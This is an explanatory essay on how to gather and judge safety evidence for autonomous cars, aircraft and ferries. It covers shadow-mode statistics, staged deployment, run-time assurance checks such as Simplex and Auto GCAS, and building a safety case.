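If human drivers cover 275 million miles with silent software on board and nobody dies, the rule of three gives a bound on the death rate under human driving, not under the software, because the software never controlled the vehicle. To get a bound for the software, engineers have to estimate what would have happened each time it disagreed with the driver, and every such estimate has its own error.

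Suppose a shadow test recognises a fraction s of the fatal crashes that the software would have caused. If it finds none in n miles, the upper bound on the software's fatal crash rate is 3/(sn) per mile. If s is one half, the required distance doubles to 550 million miles. But nobody knows s for fatal crashes, because there are no real ones to check the test against.

The method may also report crashes that would not have happened. If it reports one false fatal crash per million miles, it will report about 275 over the whole distance, along with about three real ones if the software is as safe as a human driver. Subtracting the expected number of false crashes doesn't work, even if engineers know the average rate exactly, because the actual number varies by about 17 through chance alone.

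*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions about any claim that a treatment caused no harm: how thoroughly did anyone look for harm, and how many patients did they follow, for how long? A company with a large fleet can report an impressive distance covered and still be unable to show that it looked thoroughly for problems.

A log can also mislead by leaving out detail. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) analyses a safety monitor that either allows a planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In one calculation, the monitor makes about 900 billion correct decisions and then one mistake. If the log records whether the mistake was a false alarm or a missed hazard, a cautious analysis requires roughly 10 trillion further correct decisions to restore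 95% confidence. An analysis that ignores the kind of mistake requires about a thousand times fewer, which is far too optimistic.

Under weaker starting assumptions, no amount of further success restores confidence after a miss. The assessor may have trusted the monitor only because it seemed never to miss a hazard. One miss rules that out, and the earlier successes may have been luck. Salako and Muhammad's calculations assume that engineers have classified every decision correctly. Many classifications in a shadow log are estimates, so the log justifies even less confidence than they calculate.

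### One hazard among a thousand disagreements

Most of the work in a silent trial goes into sorting disagreements between the software and the driver. Suppose they disagree once per 100 kilometres, and in one of every 1,000 disagreements the software's action would have put someone in danger. A trial of 100,000 kilometres would then produce 1,000 disagreements, including one real hazard. At five minutes per disagreement, reviewers would need about 83 hours to check them all.

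Reviewers will also make mistakes. If they wrongly class 1% of the false leads as hazards, they report about ten spurious hazards beside the real one, and the estimated rate is 11 times too high. A second, more careful review of everything classed as a hazard removes most of these errors and takes little work, since only 11 cases need it.

Suppose the triggers catch only half the hazards. The log looks the same, but the true rate is one hazard per 50,000 kilometres instead of one per 100,000. Engineers can loosen the triggers to catch the other half. If this raises the number of saved disagreements from one to ten per 100 kilometres, reviewers have to spend 750 hours checking 9,000 more cases to find one more hazard in every 100,000 kilometres.

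More driving reduces the uncertainty due to chance, but not the uncertainty about what share of hazards the triggers catch. Over a million kilometres, the original triggers would find about ten hazards. Allowing for chance, their long-run average would be between 4.8 and 18.4 per million kilometres. If engineers know only that the triggers catch between 30% and 80% of hazards, the true hazard rate could be anywhere from 6 to 61 per million kilometres. Unlimited driving would remove the effect of chance, but the range would still be 12.5 to 33.

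Reviewing random clips gives some idea of what the triggers miss. Engineers can also estimate this by comparing two triggers that work differently. Suppose a trigger based on the car's path finds 20 hazards and one based on a danger score finds 15, with ten on both lists. The danger-score trigger caught half of the 20 hazards that the path trigger found. If it catches half of all hazards, there were about 30 in total. The two triggers found 25 between them, so they missed about five. This assumes that a hazard missed by one trigger is no more likely to be missed by the other. But both triggers miss an unlit cyclist whom neither the driver nor the software detects, so the real number of missed hazards is probably higher.

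### What a shadow log measures well

Some quantities can be measured without guessing what would have happened if the software had been in control. How often fog occurs or other cars cut in, for example, depends little on the software's decisions. *When Is an Automated Driving System Safe Enough for Deployment* (Op den Camp, de Gelder and Broos, 2023) reports 6,316 cut-ins in more than 110,000 kilometres of ordinary European motorway driving, or about one every 17 kilometres. The most common gap between the cars was 0.65 seconds in the Netherlands and 0.85 in Germany, although the German sample had only 161 cut-ins, so the difference may be due to chance.

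For events like these, the rule of three does apply to shadow data. If the ferry makes 3,000 crossings and never meets a drifting rowing boat, the upper bound on the rate is one such meeting per 1,000 crossings, provided its sensors would have detected the boat. The person steering can still have some effect on how often these events happen. For example, a driver who keeps a long gap will have more cars cut in than software that follows closely.

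Silent running is also good at finding situations that nobody thought of. A developer can fix a fault after seeing it once, without knowing how often it occurs. Reviewers can also use the log to estimate roughly how much is still undiscovered. If they sort 10,000 saved events into types, and 50 of the types have occurred only once, the chance that the next saved event will be of a new type is about 50 in 10,000, or 0.5%. If this figure stops falling as the trial goes on, many types probably remain undiscovered. The estimate covers only the events that the triggers save, and it depends on how finely the reviewers divide the types.

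A third good use is comparing two versions of the software on the same inputs. Suppose the old version brakes needlessly 60 times over a stretch of driving and the new one 40 times. If they had driven on different roads, chance alone would produce a difference this large about once in 18 comparisons, so the result would be weak evidence of an improvement. If both versions process the same traffic, engineers can match the events. Suppose 30 happened to both versions, 30 only to the old one and 10 only to the new one. Chance alone would produce a split as uneven as 30 to 10 only about once in 450 comparisons. The method can't reveal hazards that both versions overlook.

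### What an update does to the count

A clean record applies only to the version of the software that produced it. MITRE's *Safety Building Blocks of Highly Automated Vehicles* (2021) warns that after an update, earlier real or simulated miles may no longer indicate how safe the system is. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* gives the same warning about new equipment and new operating areas.

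If RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars received an update every three months, each version would drive about 5.5 million miles. With no deaths, the upper bound on the death rate would be 55 per 100 million miles, or 50 times the human rate. If the count restarted with each update, the bound would never improve, however many years the fleet drove.

Shadow recordings stay useful longer than the count, because engineers can run the new version on the old inputs. This works best with continuous recordings, because the cars saved clips based on where the old version disagreed.

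Bayesian methods let an assessor keep some of the old evidence after a small change instead of wasting all of it. The assessor states a belief about the failure rate before the test, called a prior, then uses the results to update it and calculate the probability that the rate is below some limit. The 95% in the rule of three, by contrast, only describes how unlikely a failure-free record would be if the car's failure rate were above the bound. However, *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out that Bayesian methods normally need a complete prior, with a probability for every possible failure rate, and hardly anyone can justify one.

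Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by requiring much less from the assessor, who might say only, "I am 80% confident that the failure rate is below one in 10,000." The method then gives the least favourable result across all priors that fit this statement.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) uses it to apply evidence from winter driving to summer driving. They assume 80% confidence that the car fails in fewer than one in 10,000 traffic situations in each season, and 90% confidence that summer is no more dangerous than winter. They ask how confident an assessor can be that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000.

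After 200 summer situations without a failure, the result is 84.4%. Adding 1,000 clean winter situations raises it to 89.9%, about as much as 120 more summer situations would. More winter driving beyond that adds almost nothing, because it can't show whether summer is no worse than winter. The paper bases its 90% on adverse situations making up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. Those percentages make the assumption plausible, but getting from them to 90% is a judgement.

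The car's software stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022) do consider a change to the car in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, but they assume the change is an improvement. That is harder to defend than an assumption about the weather. Weather statistics can show that summer has less rain, but an update that fixes one fault can introduce another that nobody has noticed. Comparing both versions on the same shadow inputs gives some evidence for the assumption, but only for the recorded situations.

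The count can also stop being meaningful if driving conditions change, even when the software stays the same. Suppose a car fails once per ten million miles on easy roads and once per 100,000 miles on difficult ones. If 1% of its driving is difficult, it fails about once every five million miles. If that share rises to 20%, it fails about once every 480,000 miles, or about ten times as often. To account for this, *Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) estimates a separate failure rate for each set of conditions from the whole fleet's data, then combines these rates with the conditions each car meets. The paper demonstrates the method on invented examples because Popov found no public accident data with enough detail.

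### Koopman's objection to accumulating miles

Many developers would say they don't have to prove everything before the first driverless trip, because they can start with a few cars and add more as accident-free miles accumulate. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021) models this phased approach mathematically. It aims to show that an accident is sufficiently unlikely during the early phase, which is a more modest claim than that the cars match a good human driver.

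Accident-free driving is easier to predict over short distances. If an assessor begins with no opinion about the accident rate and sees n miles without an accident, the probability that the next m miles will also be accident-free is about n/(n + m). After a million accident-free miles, this is 91% for the next 100,000 miles but only 50% for the next million. A cautious company would therefore expand in small steps.

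Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such schemes won't work the way their supporters hope. His main objection is that removing the driver to test whether the car is safe is itself unsafe. A small fleet limits how many people are exposed, but a pedestrian in front of one of its cars faces the full risk of software that nobody has yet shown to be safe. The company must decide to run the first driverless miles based entirely on what it already believes about the car's safety.

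He also rejects the argument that the software is "probably perfect", which comes from much simpler machines. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), an assessor is 70% confident that a nuclear reactor's protection system has no faults. Tests without a failure can then only increase confidence in the system. If the assessor saw no chance of it being fault-free, a very long run of successes could eventually *reduce* confidence, because the tests may have resembled one another. A reactor's protection system may be simple enough to have no faults, but nobody can reasonably believe this of driving software built on neural networks.

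Koopman and Widen add that being safer than human drivers on average would not be enough, because a fleet could save passengers' lives while killing more pedestrians and still cause fewer deaths overall. They want safety predictions to rest on conformity with the industry's safety standards.

Koopman's case against relying on miles alone seems right if one accepts RAND's arithmetic. Kalra and Paddock reach the same conclusion about test-driving, but they think pilot studies may be essential before wide use because some uncertainty will remain under any method. Shadow mode avoids Koopman's charge of endangering the public, but only by giving up the real outcomes that phased deployment was supposed to provide.

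### Combining miles with scenario tests

The strongest reply to Koopman combines road miles with simulation instead of relying on miles alone to prove safety. Ordinary driving shows how often each kind of situation occurs, and simulation shows how often the car crashes in it. Op den Camp and colleagues at the Dutch research organisation TNO multiply the two. If a cut-in happens every 17 kilometres and the simulated car crashes in one cut-in out of a million, cut-ins cause one crash per 17 million kilometres. Adding up the results for all kinds of situation, weighted by the harm each crash does, gives an upper limit on the total risk.

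Shadow mode fits well into this scheme because it can supply the frequencies without the outcomes. But the categories have to cover the whole operational design domain, because the calculated risk leaves out any situation missing from the list. Op den Camp and colleagues also warn against simulating only situations that look dangerous, since poor software can cause a crash in an ordinary one.

Crashes are rare in simulation too, so engineers use importance sampling, which means making dangerous behaviour more common in the simulator and correcting for this afterwards. If a very tight cut-in is one in 10,000 on the road and one in ten in the simulator, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. Mcity's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) claimed that a University of Michigan system of this kind could reduce the required test miles by 99.99%.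 *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) combines a crash rate estimated in this way with tests on predefined scenarios, and also uses the simulated traffic to look for unexpected failures. The saving is real only if the correction uses the right road frequencies. If tight cut-ins are really one in 1,000, the estimate of the crashes they cause is ten times too low.

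### When to stop testing

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) starts from the problem that developers lack a good rule for when to stop testing. A developer may have tested every kind of situation on a list and still not know the residual risk, which is the chance of failure that remains. The paper defines this risk as the probability θ that the car fails in a situation drawn at random from real operation. It calculates θ = Σ θᵢ Opᵢ, where θᵢ is the chance of failure in one kind of situation and Opᵢ is that kind's share of operation.

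For the ferry, suppose a shadow log shows that 70% of encounters are crossings, 25% are head-on meetings and 5% are overtakings. The software passes 3,000 simulated tests of each kind, drawn in realistic proportions, without a failure. The rule of three gives a bound of one in 1,000 for each kind, and so for the total. Another 3,000 clean crossing tests would lower the total to 0.65 in 1,000, while 3,000 more overtaking tests would lower it only to 0.975. The owner can stop when the total falls below the risk that the assessors are willing to accept. (The three bounds hold together with at least 85% confidence, rather than 95%.)

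Zhao and colleagues also show that neither scenario tests nor ordinary driving is always better at removing faults. In a world with 100 kinds of situation, a fault might cause a failure in 1% of situations of one kind. Running 100 tests of each kind, 10,000 in total, leaves a 37% chance of missing the fault. Testing 10,000 situations chosen at random from ordinary driving leaves a 90% chance if that kind makes up 0.1% of driving, but almost no chance if it makes up 20%. Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a car much safer. In a study of large IBM systems that the paper cites, more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years.

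The last difficulty is that a simulator's failure rate may differ from the rate on the road. Zhao and colleagues propose accepting a simulator only if a test shows that the two rates agree within a stated margin. In their example, 17 of 500 road situations (3.4%) end in a near miss, compared with 45 of 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The simulator fails the test for a margin of two percentage points. After an improvement it passes, and 50,000 further simulated situations give a rate of 2.83%. Adding the margin on both sides puts the real rate between about 0.7% and 5.0%, with 90% confidence.

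The 500 road situations alone give a range of 2.1% to 4.7% at the same confidence, so the margin is too wide for the simulation to add anything. A narrower margin would help, but checking it takes more driving on real roads. The example also works only because near misses are common. The 500 road situations would almost certainly include no deaths, so there would be no real death rate to compare the simulator with.

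## Letting commands through: staged authority and run-time checks

The ferry's owner will eventually have to let the software steer while the evidence for it is still incomplete. To limit the harm a wrong command can do, the owner can widen the software's authority in stages, starting with slow crossings in good weather and the master at the controls. Engineers can also send every command through a permanent run-time check, which replaces any command that fails. The two methods overlap, because a stage may be a strict setting of the check, like the limits on acceleration and steering rate in the *EDGAR* van.

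### Limits that can be loosened one at a time

For the ferry, the owner might begin with limits like these.

| What is limited | First stage | What the first stage leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 6 knots | Turns and stops at the normal 12 knots |
| Area | The middle of the strait | Shallow water, the harbour entrance and docking |
| Weather | Daylight and light wind | Radar clutter from waves, and drift in a strong wind |
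| Force | 10 degrees of rudder | Hard turns to avoid a boat detected late |
| Duration | One crossing at a time | Faults that build up over hours, such as a program slowly filling its memory |
| Supervision | The master at the wheel | What happens when nobody corrects a mistake |

A limit can create its own hazard. At 6 knots instead of 12, the ferry would hit something with a quarter of the energy but would spend twice as long in the path of crossing ships. Its rudder would also be less effective, because less water would flow past it. With the rudder limited to 10 degrees, the master has to take over for any sharp turn.

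It helps to loosen one limit at a time. If the owner allows night crossings and full speed in the same week, and the ferry then starts passing other ships too closely, nobody can tell from the log which change caused it.

### What opens the next stage

A long run of clean crossings is good evidence that a ferry's software can hold a course, but it can be very weak evidence that the software can avoid ships. Suppose the owner lets the software move to the next stage after 500 crossings in which the master never had to step in, and the ferry manages this during a quiet spring. If only 12 of those crossings involved a ship on a collision course, software that mishandles 22% of such encounters would still have had a 5% chance of a perfect record.

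The rule should therefore count encounters of each kind, with minimum numbers in wind, in rain and in heavy traffic. Engineers should also compare the results of each stage with what the simulator predicted. They should explain any large difference, even if nothing dangerous happened, before they use the simulator to justify the next stage.

No stage can provide direct evidence about the conditions that the next stage adds, but shadow mode can fill part of this gap. If the software steers a ship by day and runs in shadow mode after dark, then by the time the owner has to decide whether to let it steer at night, engineers will have some evidence of how well it detects other vessels in the dark.

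### What sends the software back

The owner should set the rule for sending software back a stage before the stage begins, because it is easy to find excuses for a bad result afterwards. Suppose one necessary takeover per 100 crossings is acceptable, and the software goes back after three or more in any block of 100. Software that exactly meets the standard would fail by bad luck in 8% of blocks, while software four times worse would fail in 76%. Sending it back after two takeovers would catch the worse software sooner, raising the 76% to 91%, but would also hold back more good software, raising the 8% to 26%.

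Turning the ferry towards another ship even once is enough to send the software back a stage. A radar fault or a software update can also undermine the evidence from earlier stages, and the software may then have to go back several stages, perhaps as far as shadow mode.

### The X-62A

The US Air Force's X-62A is a two-seat F-16 that engineers can program to handle like other aircraft. In late 2022, the Air Force and DARPA, the US military's research agency, let AI software fly it with a safety pilot aboard. The opponents and weapons were simulated. According to DARPA (2023), the team had no major problems but found that the flights differed in some ways from its simulations.

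In 2023 the AI flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were just over a second apart. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights.

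A much older safety system made such rapid changes possible. According to the aviation publication The Air Current, the system monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, a "safety trip" disconnects the experimental software, steadies the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot. Engineers had proven the system in the late 1990s and left it unchanged when they installed the AI. An official quoted by the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) said the team could update the AI after a flight and fly the new version within hours. The exercises also had their own stopping rules. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the developers, mentions a minimum altitude of 10,000 feet.

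Earlier tests had relied heavily on simulated sensor inputs. DefenseScoop's *Air Force expands autonomous flight tests with live, AI-enabled intercepts* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the AI used live infrared data instead and intercepted a real T-38 jet 27 times in eight flights. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes a parallel programme in which the school installed another company's AI and tested improved rules for keeping it within limits set by the user.

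The team added a real opponent and real sensor data at different times, and kept the safety pilot and the safety trips throughout. The public accounts don't include the results the team required before each step or the number of times the safety trips disconnected the AI. Kohler (2024) reports that the safety pilots never had to use their switch during the dogfights. That is encouraging, but a safety trip can disconnect the AI without the pilot using the switch.

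### A container ship and a robotaxi

In 2017, Yara, a Norwegian fertiliser company, expected to sail its electric container ship, the *Yara Birkeland*, with a crew at first, control it remotely from 2019 and let it sail autonomously from 2020. The ship entered commercial service only in 2022, with a crew aboard, and Yara then planned two more years of trials. Outsiders can't learn from such a timetable what evidence the owner would need before moving to the next stage.

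gCaptain, a shipping publication, describes a single voyage by another Norwegian ship, the *Eidsvaag Pioner*, which carries feed to fish farms. In a test led by Kongsberg, the ship left its dock, sailed between islands while avoiding other vessels, manoeuvred beside an ocean fish farm and returned to dock. The trip lasted 13 hours and covered about 160 nautical miles. A crew stayed aboard, and a captain and an engineer on shore monitored the ship and occasionally controlled it. The voyage is good evidence that the equipment can work together for half a day. It is harder to say how well the software steers, because the account does not separate its work from the captain's.

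Waymo has gone further with its robotaxis by removing the person who could take over immediately. Its cars first drove on public roads with nobody in the driver's seat in 2017, in a suburb of Phoenix, and the company opened driverless rides to the public there in 2020. It has since added cities one at a time, often carrying its own employees before the public.

Waymo's employees began taking driverless rides on freeways in 2024, and the public followed in November 2025, years after the service started on city streets. Although freeways have no pedestrians or crossings, a car that stops in its lane is in much more danger there, so a fallback that works in town may not work on a freeway.

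A driverless car service can restrict when its cars operate without returning a driver to every car. In late 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and asked the company to keep the cars off the road while children were getting on and off. This would have restored a limit on operating hours. Waymo relied on software changes instead and recalled its software that December.

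### Checking one command

Each time Waymo updates its software, it becomes unclear how much the miles driven on earlier versions still show about its safety. A run-time check is appealing partly because it can stay the same while the software changes. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) explain that the check doesn't depend on how the main software chose a command, so engineers don't have to verify the check again after every update. They add that the check should increase confidence in a system, but that developers still need some confidence in the main software.

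The check has to make sure that the machine is safe now and that it will still have a safe way out after each command. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour towards a wall two feet away. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no command can prevent a crash.

In one example, a car is travelling at 20 metres per second towards a stationary lorry 44 metres ahead. The check runs ten times a second, and its fallback is to brake to a stop.

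1. The driving software sends a command to hold the current speed for the next tenth of a second.
2. The check simulates the result. The car will still be travelling at 20 metres per second, with 42 metres left.
3. The check calculates whether the fallback would work from there. The brakes take 0.3 seconds to act, during which the car covers 6 metres. Braking at 6 metres per second squared then takes 20²/(2 × 6), or about 33 metres, so the car needs about 39 metres in total.
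4. Since 39 is less than 42, the check passes the command.

A tenth of a second later, the same command would leave 40 metres, and the check passes it too. The next command would leave only 38 metres, so the check replaces it with braking, and the car stops just over half a metre from the lorry.

### When the brakes are weaker than the model

The check can work as designed and still fail if its model overestimates the car's braking. If the real brakes produce only 5 metres per second squared, the car needs 46 metres to stop, so the check has already passed a command that leaves too little room, at 42 metres. Even if the car began the fallback at that point, it would hit the lorry at 6.3 metres per second. The check passes one more command and starts braking at 40 metres, so the car hits the lorry at about 7.7 metres per second, or 17 miles per hour.

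Such an error can easily arise when an early stage is run in good conditions. Engineers may have measured braking of 6 metres per second squared on dry roads in summer, and the car may not drive on a wet road until autumn. Ordinary driving may not reveal the error, because a gentle stop doesn't show how hard the car could have braked.

The obvious remedy is to assume weaker brakes. If the check assumed braking at 4.5 metres per second squared, it would require about 50 metres. But many drivers stay two seconds behind the car ahead, which is 40 metres at this speed, so a check that also assumed the car ahead might stop dead would rule out ordinary following. The check could instead assume that the car ahead brakes at no more than 8 metres per second squared and so needs at least 25 metres to stop. A gap of about 25 metres would then be enough, unless the car ahead hits something and stops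 much faster.

### Switching to the fallback or adjusting the command

The oldest common design is the Simplex architecture, which *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates to about twenty years earlier. It has an advanced controller that is not fully verified, a simple, verified backup, and a monitor that switches between them. The braking example works this way if full braking is the backup.

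The monitor also needs a rule for switching back to the advanced controller. If it switches back as soon as the car slows slightly, the advanced controller may speed up again, and the car will alternate between accelerating and braking. This is uncomfortable for passengers and wears out the actuators. Engineers can avoid it with a latch, which keeps the backup in control until the car meets a separate condition, such as coming to a stop.

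Proving in advance that the backup controller is safe can be difficult, especially if it is a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that run-time checks can replace that proof. In one of its case studies, neural-network controllers steered groups of simulated F-16s without a collision, even though the controllers sometimes produced unsafe commands.

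A predictive safety filter can adjust a command instead of choosing between two controllers. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, set the filter this problem at every step:

minimise ‖u_L − u₀‖, subject to x₀ = the current state, xᵢ₊₁ = f(xᵢ, uᵢ), xᵢ ∈ X, uᵢ ∈ U, and x_N ∈ S.

Here u_L is the command that the learning software proposes. The filter searches for a plan of N commands whose first command, u₀, is as close as possible to u_L, and the machine carries out u₀. The function f is the model that predicts each state x from the one before. X is the set of permitted states, such as positions that don't overlap with the lorry, and U is the set of commands the actuators can carry out. The plan must end in S, a set of states in which a simple controller can keep the machine safe indefinitely. For the car, S might contain every position in which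 it has stopped short of the lorry. Wabersich and Zeilinger also restrict the plan to conditions in which the model is known to be accurate.

A simplified example with no brake delay shows the difference from Simplex. The car is 43 metres from the lorry and travelling at 20 metres per second when the software commands an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared for half a second. This would leave the car 32.9 metres from the lorry when it needs 35.0 to stop, so the filter cannot pass the command. The closest safe command is to brake at about 0.2 metres per second squared, whereas a Simplex monitor would command full braking at 6 metres per second squared. The gentler braking only postpones the hard braking, because half a second later the car has exactly enough room to stop and full braking is the only safe plan.

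When the filter can't find a new plan, it follows the rest of the last one it found, which already leads to a safe state. This is why it makes a complete plan at every step even though it normally uses only the first command.

The old plan is safe only if the model that produced it was right. Wabersich and Zeilinger's paper includes a version that allows for an uncertain model by tightening the limits on the planned states, so that the machine stays safe with a chosen probability. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), they warn that even minor deviations from the model can make a filter fail. They add a second calculation that permits small violations of the limits, so it always has a solution and can steer the machine back to where the filter works. This is useful if the limit is the edge of a lane with a hard shoulder beyond it, but less useful if crossing the limit means hitting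 a lorry. The evidence in both papers comes from simulated examples, including a pendulum that must not swing too far.

### Auto GCAS

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, has protected F-16 pilots since 2014. It uses satellite navigation and a stored map of the terrain to predict where the aircraft would go if it began to recover now. If that path comes too close to the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

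In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor radioed him to recover. The jet's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) pulled it up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

Hobbs and colleagues list the requirements for Auto GCAS in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Putting collision prevention last helped pilots accept the system. For example, Auto GCAS must not act during landing or aerial refuelling, and the pilot can interrupt it or switch it off. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off, and they would then lose its protection.

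To avoid false recoveries, the designers of Auto GCAS needed to know when a pilot would already have acted. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Researchers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the last moment when a recovery would barely clear the ground. If Auto GCAS waits until less than 1.5 seconds remain, an alert pilot should have pulled up already. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 400 knots loses about 150 metres of height in that time.

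*Auto GCAS*, by Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved since September 2014. Neither page is dated, so one count may be older. Each save is an estimate of what would have happened without the system, but a fairly reliable one, because the ground doesn't react and the system waits so long before acting. Neither organisation reports how many needless recoveries the system made or how many hours the aircraft flew.

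*Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) points out that Auto GCAS contains no machine learning. The system also normally checks a human pilot rather than an AI. Its record is therefore strong evidence that a simple check can keep a pilot from flying into fixed terrain, but weaker evidence that a check would work on a neural network flying among moving traffic.

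Civil aviation has a standard for applying the same approach to less proven software. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), known as F3269, offers run-time assurance as an alternative to establishing safety during design. It covers functions not built to traditional aerospace standards, which could include a neural network. The 2017 version applied only to unmanned aircraft. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* calls the two versions the first certification recommendations for run-time assurance. Developers who follow the standard must still show that the check's model is accurate for their particular aircraft.

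### What the check shares with the system it guards

A check can calculate braking distances perfectly and still pass a fatal command if its data omits an obstacle. Suppose the driving software misses one obstacle in 1,000. If the check uses the software's list of obstacles, it misses the same ones. If it has its own radar, which misses one in 100, and the misses are independent, only one obstacle in 100,000 is missed by both.

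Conditions such as heavy rain can affect both the software and the check. If a tenth of the software's misses happen in rain that also blinds the check's radar, about one obstacle in 9,000 gets past both. The separate radar still helps, but far less than in the first calculation. Volvo's built-in emergency braking, which Uber had disabled before the crash in Tempe, was a safeguard with its own sensors.

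A shared power supply can have the same effect. In May 2023, an F-16 partly lost electrical power 11 seconds after taking off into cloud in South Korea. Within about 30 seconds its navigation system, parts of its main display and Auto GCAS had all failed, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024). The main and backup instruments gave conflicting readings of the aircraft's orientation. The pilot could not work out which way was up or start an automatic recovery, and ejected at 710 feet.

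Auto GCAS is also designed not to act if a system it depends on has failed. This is sensible, because with wrong navigation data it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. But the pilot can then lose Auto GCAS at the same moment as the instruments, which is when it is most needed.

### When stopping is not safe

Every design described here depends on a fallback that leaves the machine somewhere safe. A car can usually stop, while an ordinary aircraft has to keep flying, perhaps in a circle.

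In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. The taxi braked but hit her as well. Its software misjudged the kind of collision and, as a fallback, pulled the car over to the side of the road, dragging the woman about six metres while she was trapped underneath. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. Pulling over is a reasonable response to many collisions, but here the car would have done less harm by staying where it was.

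*Autonomy for Ferries and Harbour Buses* (Enevoldsen, Blanke and Galeazzi, 2023) describes the Greenhopper, a 12-metre Danish ferry built for a 600-metre crossing. Its planner simulates each leg of a possible route and discards any that would bring the ferry too close to land or another vessel. It scales the clear space around a vessel to that vessel's length. Many small boats don't broadcast their length, so the planner assumes at least 25 metres. The researchers chose that figure because the ferry needs about 17.5 metres to stop at its usual 3 knots. They based this stopping distance on emergency stops with the real ferry.

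If the planner finds no safe route, the ferry calls a control centre for help, or stops and signals an emergency. Stopping is often reasonable at 3 knots on a short crossing, but the larger ferry in the strait might stop directly in front of the cargo ship, which could need far more room to avoid it.

A check for that ferry would therefore need several fallbacks. Auto ACAS, a related system that prevents collisions between aircraft, considers nine manoeuvres. Hobbs and colleagues write that such systems commonly wait until only one manoeuvre would still work, then carry it out. This minimises needless interventions, but it suits a fighter better than a ferry, because the collision regulations call for early and obvious action. The ferry's check would have to act while several manoeuvres would still work. It would also have to predict the movements of a cargo ship whose officers might already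 be turning, whereas Auto GCAS only has to avoid terrain, which doesn't move.

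## What a safety case can claim, and what regulators ask for

By now the ferry's owner has simulation results, a summer of shadow logs, records of advisory crossings, and records of some crossings in which the software steered under strict limits. Before the software can steer on ordinary crossings, the owner has to use this evidence to argue that the software is safe, and usually also has to convince an authority.

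### A safety case for the ferry

*The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes how engineers divide a large claim into smaller ones until a piece of evidence supports each. They often draw the result as a tree.

The top claim for the ferry might be: "From June to September, in daylight and in winds below 10 metres per second, the software steers this ferry across the strait at least as safely as its masters do, provided that a master is on the bridge and can override it." The shadow log can supply the baseline for this comparison. The masters were steering during the silent crossings, so the recorded tracks show, without any need to estimate a counterfactual, how often the masters passed too close to another ship.

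Five smaller claims could support the large one.

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption that joins them | Finding that would defeat the link |
|---|---|---|---|
| The software chooses safe manoeuvres | Simulated encounters | The simulated ferry, radar and traffic are close enough to the real ones | In paired trials at sea, the ferry passes other ships much closer than it did in the simulator |
| The software detects the vessels it will meet | Shadow mode over one summer | The review would have revealed any vessel the software missed | A radar on shore recorded a boat that appears nowhere in the ferry's log |
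| The master corrects wrong commands in time | Advisory trials | A master who supervises the software is as alert as one who judges its advice | Masters in a bridge simulator take over too late when the software steers |
| The ferry carries out the commands safely | Staged operation | The next stage resembles the last one | At full speed, the ferry needs more room to turn than the run-time check allows |
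| The evidence belongs to this software and this ship | Marker commands and records of each version | Nobody changed the configuration between checks | The rudder moved during a silent crossing without an order from the master |

The third assumption is the weakest. In advisory mode, the software's advice has no effect until the master acts on it, so a distracted master only misses some advice. When the software steers, its command takes effect unless the master intervenes, so a distracted master lets a wrong turn go ahead. The advisory trial therefore tested a different task from the one in the claim.

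The trial may also have produced very little data. Suppose the software gave wrong advice eight times and the master rejected it seven times. The observed success rate would be 88%, but with only eight cases the true rate could be anywhere from 47% to over 99%. A better test would put masters in a bridge simulator, let the software steer for an hour, and then make it turn the wrong way.

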